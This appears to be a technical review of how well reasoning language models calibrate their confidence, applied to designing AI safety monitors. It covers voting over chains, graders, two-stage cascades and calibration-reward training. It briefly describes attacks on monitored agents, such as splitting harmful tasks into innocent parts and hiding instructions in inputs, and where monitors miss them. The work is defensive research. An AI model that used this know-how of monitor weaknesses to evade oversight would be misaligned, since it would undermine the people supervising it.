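When stating confidence as plain numbers, the reasoning models were hardly better calibrated than the ordinary ones, and the GLM model was clearly worse. But they were much better at ranking their answers, with AUROC gains of 0.08 to 0.15. Yoon and colleagues consider plain numbers the inferior format because calibration generally suffers, but an operator who only needs to sort cases might well prefer them for a reasoning model.

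### Detours and hedges

One question in the study is which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The DeepSeek-trained model reaches Cleisthenes early in its reasoning and never changes its answer, but its confidence rises when the reasoning mentions that Cleisthenes created the council, falls when Pericles comes up as a possible answer, and rises again when the model rules him out.

To see whether this happens generally, the researchers stopped each chain of thought at eleven evenly spaced points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

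The researchers then removed parts of the DeepSeek-trained model's chains and asked the model for its confidence again. In one test, they had GPT-4.1 remove hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, they had it remove all the detours, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

| Chain of thought | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: AUROC |
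|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No detours | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking matter most. The evidence is strong for calibration, which was about as bad with a chain of thought that lacked both as with no chain at all. The evidence is weaker for ranking, because the chain that lacked both still kept about half of the AUROC gain from reasoning on TriviaQA and more than four fifths of it on NonambigQA.

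Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its confidence scores got better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it then stated 95% or 65% confidence almost every time, and most answers at 95% were right while most at 65% were wrong. Part of this result may come from GPT-4.1, whose own knowledge of the answers could have influenced how it rewrote the doubtful passages.

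Ordinary models can learn the habit from examples. Seeing three of the DeepSeek-trained model's chains raised the ordinary GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.631 to 0.796 and cut its calibration error from 0.150 to 0.029. Adding "Wait," to the end of reasoning models' chains to make them think longer didn't reliably help.

### From no reasoning to a few hundred tokens

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) come closest to comparing direct and reasoning-first confidence. They tested the same DeepSeek-trained model, which they call DeepSeek R1-32B, on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off or by adding "Wait," when it stopped too soon.

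Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, which is little better than guessing. The AUROC rose to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning and to 0.88 with the longest chains. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones. Both averages are high, but an operator needs the gap between them to rank answers.

Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, and the questions ranged from school arithmetic to competition problems, so the overall figures partly reflect how well the model recognized hard problems. The factual questions are a cleaner test. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy barely changed (51% to 53%), but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

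Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty and has to discover its uncertainty by writing out alternatives. To support this, they had GPT-4o mini read the model's reasoning chains and predict its answer. At the longest reasoning budget, GPT-4o mini's uncertainty about that answer identified the model's errors almost as well as the model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). But the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they didn't carry quite the same information.

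Even without reasoning, the model seems to have some uncertainty to report. When it answered each factual question ten times without reasoning, the spread of its answers predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.89, but the confidence it stated did not reflect this uncertainty. Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B stores a judgement of its answer immediately after writing it. A model trained to reason before every answer may just be bad at stating its confidence without that reasoning.

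### The overconfidence that remains

Other researchers have found that reasoning models are overconfident and that more reasoning can make them more so. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all released between December 2024 and February 2025. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

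The models' calibration depended heavily on how hard the questions were. Across five datasets, the correlation between Gemini's accuracy and its calibration error was −1. A model that always stated 95% would produce this pattern, because its calibration error would shrink by as much as its accuracy grew. Claude's correlation was −0.69, so its confidence adapted more to the questions.

Mei and colleagues varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On average, deeper reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more. On questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning depth, calibration error rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude.

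That last test can't show whether ranking got worse. If every answer is wrong, calibration error is the average confidence, so any increase in confidence raises it. Suppose deeper reasoning raises a model's confidence in wrong answers from 85% to 88%, and in right answers from 87% to 97%. Calibration would look worse on this test, although the two groups would probably be easier to separate. The study doesn't report AUROC or include ordinary models for comparison, so it doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues.

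*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems with several right answers, such as listing every timetable without a clash. It compared a model's confidence in its list with the share of all valid solutions that the list contained. Models that reasoned briefly typically found a few solutions and were nearly certain of them, with calibration errors above 78 percentage points. Models that reasoned at length had smaller errors, below ten points for OpenAI's o4-mini but still above 56 for the open models.

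Despite its title, this study mostly agrees with Yoon and colleagues. Longer chains of thought were associated with lower confidence, and only the long-reasoning models became less confident as the problems got harder. The prompt "Wait, there may be other solutions" helped the short-reasoning models find more answers and slightly reduced their overconfidence. Guan and colleagues suggest that overconfidence arises when a model settles too early on one line of thought. Their direct evidence, from attention patterns in an 8-billion-parameter model, is preliminary.

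Results from 2026 are mixed. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that on questions designed to trap them, small models became more confident with larger reasoning budgets, without a matching gain in accuracy. The paper warns against treating this as a general law. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated quantities such as health statistics and gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. No model's ranges contained it more than 44% of the time at any level of reasoning effort. More effort had no consistent effect, and ordinary models were about as overconfident as reasoning models.

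According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), reasoning models say "I don't know" much less often on factual questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence often stays concentrated on a few values even after training meant to improve it.

### Exploring alternatives or defending a first guess

Much of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are well calibrated in absolute terms. A model can improve a great deal and still be overconfident. The benefit of more reasoning also depends on how much the model has already done. Going from no reasoning to a few hundred tokens helped the DeepSeek-trained model considerably, but further reasoning often added little.

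How the model uses the extra tokens probably matters more than how many it writes. If it considers Pericles and finds a reason to reject him, its higher confidence in Cleisthenes has some basis. But its confidence can also rise without any new evidence if it only adds arguments for its first guess. This would explain why calibration got so much worse when the researchers removed the detours, and why ordinary models gained so little from their short chains. On SimpleQA, even a thorough search may fail because the model never learned the fact. More reasoning then mostly makes a wrong guess sound more plausible.

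The same distinction may explain why reasoning affects stated confidence and token probabilities differently. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning worsened the calibration of the answer's probability in most of their tests. They argue that this probability, measured after reasoning, mostly reflects whether the answer fits the preceding text. If a model considers three candidates and ends its reasoning with "so it must be Cleisthenes", the word "Cleisthenes" is almost certain to come next. But when the model states its confidence, the rejected candidates and the hedges are still in the text and can lower the number.

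### Judging someone else's work

Nearly all of these studies ask a model about its own answer, whereas a monitor judges text that another model or a person wrote. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers either as the model's own or as the user's. Models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own, and the gap was largest for wrong answers. For some wrong answers, models gave a confidence near zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as much as 60% when it was presented as their own. A monitor may therefore be less overconfident about the text it reads than these studies suggest.

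A model seems to lose little accuracy when it judges other models' answers instead of its own. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own answers and each other's were right. Qwen was better at predicting both, so being the stronger model helped more than having written the answer. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that the average judgement of many models predicted a model's errors better than its own repeated judgement in all but one case, a near tie. On three of six benchmarks, a simple classifier that counted features such as hedges and self-corrections in the model's reasoning did about as well as the model or better.

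But a reasoning monitor's verdict is also an answer of its own. If the monitor writes "this message is unsafe" and then states how sure it is, it is rating its own answer, and the bias towards its own answers could return. The operator could ask for the probability that the message is harmful without asking for a verdict first, or have a fresh session score the monitor's reasoning. Mei and colleagues tried something close to the second option, having a new session look for flaws in the first one's reasoning. In one case, confidence in a wrong date fell from 75% to 20% because the new session flagged the reasoning as guesswork. The method improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

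Monitors also answer a different kind of question. According to *CALIBER* (2026), a model's confidence before reasoning concerns whether it can solve the question, while its confidence afterwards concerns whether a particular answer is right. A monitor estimates the probability that the same message is harmful both times, so its two scores are easier to compare. However, the best evidence for reasoning comes from factual questions, where a model can test its answer against other candidates it remembers. Whether a message breaks a safety policy may depend on where the policy draws the line, which a model can't determine from recall.

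Even well-calibrated confidence can be too coarse to meet a strict limit on the share of wrong answers accepted when a model chooses among ten bins. Suppose a model gets 727 of 1,000 answers right, matching the DeepSeek-trained model's 72.7% accuracy on TriviaQA, and puts 400 answers in its top bin. If 95% of those are right, the bin is perfectly calibrated, but it also contains 20 of the 273 wrong answers, or about 7%. Any threshold that accepts the top bin accepts all 20, so a 1% limit would rule out accepting any answers. Chegini and colleagues applied a strict limit in their safety tests, where reasoning improved QwQ-32B's stated confidence only modestly.

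## Averaging over several reasoning chains

Running a monitor several times on the same message can recover the uncertainty between chains, which a single score near 0 or 1 hides.

### Votes and averaged probabilities

The operator can take a vote, which gives the share of chains that end in a "harmful" verdict, or average the probabilities that the model gave "harmful" after each chain. When the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, the two methods give nearly the same result. If six of ten chains end at 0.99 and four at 0.01, the vote gives 0.6 and the average is 0.598. Averaging helps more when chains end at 0.6 or 0.7, because a vote counts these the same as 0.99.

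Averaging also breaks ties between messages with the same number of votes, but the resulting differences may not mean much. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) found that once a judge model has written its reasoning, it puts almost all the probability on one rating, so weighting votes by probability added little. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), even among samples that disagreed with the majority, the median odds in favor of the sample's own answer were about 800 million to one. The useful variation comes from which chain the model writes, and the answer's probability hardly reflects it.

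*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with plain majority voting, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than majority voting, and the weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time. However, the test looked at which answer wins, so weighting could still improve the order of a review queue.

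### How many chains a strict limit needs

K votes allow at most K + 1 different scores. If p is the share of all possible chains that would end in "harmful", the standard error of the measured share is

√(p(1 − p)/K)

For p = 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with 10 chains and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many chains. With 10 chains per message, a message with a true share of 0.7 scores below one with a true share of 0.6 about 24% of the time and ties with it about 17% of the time. With 100 chains, these figures fall to about 6% and 2%.

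How much this matters at a strict limit depends on how often chains flag the harmless messages. The table compares two invented cases. The well-separated case is the earlier example, in which 60% of chains flag each harmful message and 5% flag each harmless one. In the crowded case, 99% of chains flag each harmful message, but 95% also flag each message in a small group that makes up 2% of the harmless ones. No chain flags the other harmless messages.

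| Chains per message | Well separated: recall at 1% false positives | Well separated: recall at 0.1% | Crowded: recall at 1% | Crowded: recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 95% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 74% |

Just three chains help a great deal in the well-separated case. In the crowded case, even ten chains don't help, because about 60% of the troublesome harmless messages get ten votes out of ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Those messages make up 1.2% of all harmless messages, so flagging only messages with the top score would still exceed the 1% limit. A few chains can restore intermediate scores, but separating messages at the top of the scale takes many more.

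Running a hundred chains on each of a million conversations would take a hundred million runs. The operator could instead run one chain on every conversation and a hundred more on the highest-scoring 1%, which would take only two million. But in the well-separated case, the first chain would already have missed 40% of the harmful messages.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives extra runs to the items whose scores vary most, which roughly halved evaluation time compared with giving every item the same number. That rule suits graders who want an accurate average score. A monitor with a strict limit could need more runs on messages with 95% agreement, but the rule would give them few extra runs because their votes hardly vary.

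### When agreement should be a correct probability

Agreement between samples could also be well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why this should happen in base models, which are trained only to predict text.

They sample many answers to a question and group them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. Suppose that on some set of questions this confidence is 70%, but the largest group is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the group by about 0.64, then rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1, would lower the confidence to 60%. The model's average prediction loss on these questions would fall by

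0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

So a miscalibrated model has an available improvement that it hasn't made. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this works in both directions. Write c for the model's confidence on a question x, and p(z | x) for the probability of an answer z. The adjustments they consider are

p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) × exp(τ(c)) if z is in the largest group

p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) otherwise

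where τ is any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss.

They then assume that training to predict text leaves no improvement the model could easily learn. This is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

The adjustment is easy to learn when the model can work out how likely it is to reach a given answer. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely, it has to start changing probabilities from the first token. To do this, it has to work out how likely it is to end up at "Paris" before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model can work out this probability at each point in its answer, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment.

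Chain-of-thought reasoning can break this mechanism because, on a hard problem, the model can't predict its answer before working through the problem. Reinforcement learning can also break it, because it rewards preferred or correct answers instead of minimizing prediction loss, so correcting a model's miscalibration no longer necessarily improves the training objective. In both cases, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident.

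Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on factual and mathematical questions, with 50 samples per question and models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every test, regardless of size. Instruction-tuned models were mostly overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences.

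Base models became underconfident when they reasoned about mathematics. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it was only modestly more common than the alternatives. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a base model's distribution of answers from the question alone. On school mathematics, the models whose answers were harder to predict were also worse calibrated. This supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style within one model family.

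Most monitors are instruction-tuned, and many have had reinforcement learning, so 60% agreement among the chains may not mean a 60% chance of harm. The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text, and questions about a company's own safety policy may not. But underconfidence alone wouldn't make a monitor rank messages in the wrong order.

### Errors that every chain shares

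Agreement between chains measures how consistent a monitor is. If 99% of its chains about a harmless message end in "harmful", running more of them only gives a more precise estimate of that percentage.

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes such errors more common, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters that can reason or answer without reasoning. Each model answered every question eight times. If n of the answers to a question are wrong, and nₐ of those give the particular answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

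C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If four of six wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", C is (12 + 2)/30, or about 0.47. Reasoning raised average C in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, with a median increase of 0.13. On competition mathematics, the 8B model's average rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Because reasoning also made the models more accurate, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that each model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. Average C rose in all nine combinations with enough questions.

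Reasoning did little damage overall. Agreement separated right from wrong answers slightly better without it, with an AUROC of 0.952 against 0.918 for the 8B model on the mathematics set, and 0.869 against 0.805 on the other four benchmarks. But the share of questions that the models mostly got wrong was 2.7 times smaller with reasoning.

The result doesn't apply directly to a monitor with two verdicts. Such a monitor can be wrong about a given message in only one way, so C is always 1. Althoubi's measure leaves out how many of the monitor's chains make the error, which is what matters for a monitor.

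Other evidence shows that samples often share errors. Althoubi describes an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025) that separated errors a model repeated in all fifteen samples from errors that varied. A score based on disagreement between samples detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88 but the repeated ones with 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They altered each question in several ways, such as rephrasing it or reordering the options, and measured how consistent the answers were. About 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

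Consistency still helped predict whether an answer was right. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Most errors were among the highly consistent answers largely because 90% of all answers were highly consistent. These errors are a serious problem for a review queue, where the errors that matter most are harmless messages ranked at the top.

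### Sampling one grader several times

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate four answers to each of about 1,700 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The model wrote a short explanation before each rating, with its longer built-in reasoning switched off. Averaging eight ratings per answer, instead of using one, raised the share of questions on which the best answer got the highest score from 71.7% to 81.5%.

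Most of that gain seems to come from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error, and averaging reduced ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. If ties were instead broken at random and half of those choices were right, a single rating would score about 82% and the mean of eight ratings about 84%. In a review queue, choosing at random from a large tied group would work much worse.

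Eight ratings cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the input once. Three ratings gave about 70% of the gain. Smaller models benefited more. The mean of eight ratings from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% and cost 1.2 times as much as one rating from the full model. The discount would be smaller with long chains of thought because the output makes up more of the cost.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three long-reasoning models on 17 tasks. They compared agreement among the chains with the average confidence stated in the chains that gave the most common answer. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

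| Score | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 chain | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, 2 chains | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 chains | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 8 chains | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of both, 2 chains | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both, 8 chains | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between chains with stated confidence worked better with two chains than either score alone did with eight. This is probably because two chains can only agree or disagree, which leaves many cases tied, and stated confidence then ranks the cases within each tied group. An operator who can run only two or three chains should therefore ask for a confidence in each. Del and colleagues didn't measure recall at a low false positive rate, where ties among the highest scores could still be a problem.

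Even with plain votes, the full count carries more information than the majority verdict. Dadkhahi and colleagues had reasoning judges choose between two texts or declare a tie. From the votes for each text, c₊ and c₋, they calculated

s = ½ ln((c₊ + 1)/(c₋ + 1))

A 5–4 vote gives a margin of 0.09 and a 9–0 vote gives 1.15, although the majority verdict is the same. The method then uses a small labeled set to learn how to turn this margin and the share of ties into a decision. It consistently beat majority voting on translation and general chatbot answers.

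The labeled set matters because vote counts depend on the prompt. With three slightly different prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties in 12%, 21% and 38% of cases. A monitor's operator would likewise have to reset the threshold after rewording the prompt.

### Combining different graders

Different models may vary in their mistakes in ways that repeated runs of one model can't. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combined six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which scored texts directly, without written reasoning. A small trained network weighted the models separately for each text and combined their full probability distributions over the possible ratings.

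Across ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383 for JudgeMoE and 0.304 for the same six models with equal weights. The best single model in each combination averaged 0.341, but JudgeMoE's lead over it could be due to chance. When six more combinations were included, JudgeMoE beat the best single model by 0.039 on average and in 12 of 16 cases. Its advantage over a simpler method with fixed weights was 0.025, which wasn't statistically significant.

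One weak model can make the combined ratings much less accurate. On translations rated from 1 to 5, JudgeMoE's correlation was 0.038, compared with 0.141 for the best single model. Keeping only the two best models and retraining raised it to 0.165. A weak model can lower the correlation because JudgeMoE takes a weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities. If one model gives a rating almost no probability, the combined probability can be close to zero even when the other models give that rating a high probability.

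Polarized scores would distort a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. Suppose five monitors give a message a 0.8 probability of harm, and a sixth, after reasoning, gives it 0.000001. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.67, but the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless" add up to 1, is only 0.24. When some of the monitors reason before scoring, an ordinary average or a count of votes is safer.

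The benefit of adding graders also depends on how similar their errors are. If m graders have equally large errors with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Liu and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.78 between their six models. At that correlation, averaging six graders removes only 18% of the error variance, and adding more graders could remove at most 22%. Stronger models share errors too. In Zhang and colleagues' finance test, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent, presumably partly because some questions are hard for any model.

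Giving the same model several prompts is a poor substitute for using different models. When Liu and colleagues added four reworded versions of the prompt to a pool of two models, the average correlation between errors rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.405 to 0.388.

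## Other ways to recover a fine ranking

Averaging many chains takes a lot of compute, so an operator whose scores crowd near 0 and 1 may first try recalibration, which adjusts the scores without running the model again. Recalibration can turn the scores into better probabilities, but it can't recover a lost ranking.

Temperature scaling converts each score to its log-odds (the logit scale), divides that by a constant T and converts the result back. Platt scaling instead multiplies the log-odds by a constant a and adds a constant b before converting back. Isotonic regression merges groups of scores as the CORP method does, then replaces each score with the share of bad cases in its group. The table shows the results of all three methods for four invented messages.

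| Message | Truth | Score | Temperature (T = 3) | Platt (a = 0.5, b = −2) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.811 | 0.333 |
| B | harmful | 0.99 | 0.822 | 0.574 | 0.333 |
| C | harmless | 0.99 | 0.822 | 0.574 | 0.333 |
| D | harmless | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.289 | 0 |

Temperature and Platt scaling leave A on top and B tied with C. Isotonic regression ties all three. This raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.67, because A used to rank above B and now ties with it, and a tie counts as half. The operator still can't flag B without also flagging two harmless messages.

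A better ranking requires information that the score doesn't contain. Averaging in a direct score, using digit probabilities, and sampling repeatedly all add some of that information. Requiring 90% certainty instead changes the reasoning. The remaining options take more work to set up.

### Two-stage monitors

A two-stage monitor gives every item a fast direct score and sends only the most suspicious ones to a slower monitor, which may reason. Operators usually use this design to save money. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) estimates that a monitor with a chain of thought writes ten to a hundred times as many tokens as one without. The design can also preserve a fine ranking if the operator keeps both results, because the direct score can still order items that receive the same verdict after reasoning.

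The second stage can't catch anything that the first stage lets through. The fine-tuned safety detector in Chegini and colleagues' study caught 62.6% of unsafe items at a 5% false positive rate when it scored them directly, and 40.0% at 1%. If an operator escalated everything above the 5% threshold, even a perfect second stage couldn't raise recall above 62.6%. To beat direct scoring at a final false positive rate of 1%, the second stage would have to clear four fifths of the false alarms and keep at least 64% of the escalated unsafe items.

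How small the first-stage model can be depends on the attack. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, when the attacker split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, monitors that read the agent's record step by step kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 with a 2-billion-parameter model. When the attacker hid instructions in the agent's inputs, the AUROC of the better of two such monitors fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the 2-billion-parameter one.

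The first stage also uses most of the compute, because it reads everything. In the version of Anthropic's jailbreak defence that passed on about 10% of traffic, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second. The system therefore used roughly 1/3 + 0.1, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, and Cunningham and colleagues attribute about 77% of that to the first stage. They later replaced the first classifier with a probe, which helped cut the system's compute by a factor of eight. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% extra compute. Its second stage combines a fine-tuned classifier with another probe, so these figures don't show how well a reasoning monitor would do in that position.

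OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) gives figures for a monitor with a reasoning second stage. A fast classifier first picked out conversations about biology, with a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. A reasoning monitor then looked for dangerous content, with a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on deliberately difficult cases. The false positive rate implied by these figures is about 46% if half of the test cases were dangerous, and about 5% if a tenth were. OpenAI chose to favour recall over precision. Ordinary biology questions would presumably cause far fewer false alarms than these test cases.

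A second check helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 checks the user's prompt and the model's reply. On cybersecurity, OpenAI reports recall of 74.9% for the prompt check, 79.8% for the reply check and 80.6% for the whole system. If these figures cover the same conversations, two checks that missed cases independently would together have caught about 95%.

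Google DeepMind tested a cascade that escalates cases from the middle of the scale instead of the top. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the other cases to a Gemini model. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or Gemini alone, but the error bars were wide and most of them overlapped. One such cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini on every case.

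Their error rate weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it suits monitoring where harm is rare. But escalating cases from the middle of the scale is a poor fit for a short review queue, because the queue is drawn from the highest scores, where this design never checks the probe's mistakes. Gemini also returned only a verdict, so the operator would still need the probe's score to rank the cases Gemini flagged.

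### Training on a proper scoring rule

Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to this reward and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers and states its confidence q. Its reward is

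R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so stating any other number lowers the model's average reward. At p = 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70% and 0.41 for stating 99%. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so giving worse answers for the sake of calibration would not raise the average reward.

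Some rules that reward true probabilities lack this second property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers.

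| Score | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other sets: calibration error | Six other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer's token probability, ordinary training | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate model trained to spot errors | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

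RLCR was the best calibrated of the four methods everywhere. It also ranked answers much better than stated confidence after ordinary training, which was no better than guessing. But on HotpotQA, the badly calibrated token probability ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and the separate model both had a calibration error of 0.10, but RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 and the separate model's was 0.78. A short warm-up on written examples of uncertainty analysis raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 as well, though accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

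Most of the calibration gain came from the reward. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without that analysis had an error of 0.09.

The Brier score rewards resolution as well as calibration, so this kind of training should improve ranking too. But it gives little reward for the distinctions that matter at a strict limit. If the true probability of harm is 0.999 and a monitor outputs 0.99, the error adds only (0.009)², or about 0.00008, to the average penalty. Outputting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7 adds more than a hundred times as much.

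*CALIBER*, from researchers at the AI company Cohere, trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The model attempts each question several times during training. The target for the early confidence is the share of those attempts that succeed, and the target for the late confidence is whether that attempt's answer is right. At first, the early confidence collapsed to a handful of values. All attempts at a question share the same early target, so the reward for the early confidence hardly varied between them, and the other rewards dominated training. Training the early confidence alone for the first 100 to 400 steps fixed this.

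The next table shows results on mathematics problems for some of the methods in the same study, which used its own version of RLCR.

| Training method | 7B: calibration error | 7B: AUROC | 30B: calibration error | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| RLCR (confidence after reasoning) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
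| CALIBER (both) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning was almost perfectly calibrated but ranked its answers no better than chance. It probably stated a number close to its average accuracy of 83% every time. CALIBER improved both calibration and ranking for the 7B model, but it didn't improve the 30B model's ranking over RLCR's. The researchers used these same problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, so small differences mean little. On GPQA's science questions, CALIBER gave the 7B model the lowest calibration error of any method, 0.093, but an AUROC of only 0.585.

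Both studies tested question answering and measured AUROC, so they don't show how much recall a monitor would gain at a 1% limit. Developers could adapt CALIBER's early target by training a monitor to predict, before reasoning, what share of its own chains would end in "harmful". The monitor would then estimate the agreement score without running the chains.

### Length and token confidence

A chain of thought comes with continuous measurements that don't depend on the final label. The simplest is its length, and another is the probability the model assigned to each token. An operator could use either to sort the items a monitor has already called harmful, putting those with the shortest chains or the highest token probabilities first, although neither measures harm.

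A method called DeepConf measures token confidence from the 20 likeliest tokens at each position:

cₜ = −(1/20) Σⱼ log pₜⱼ

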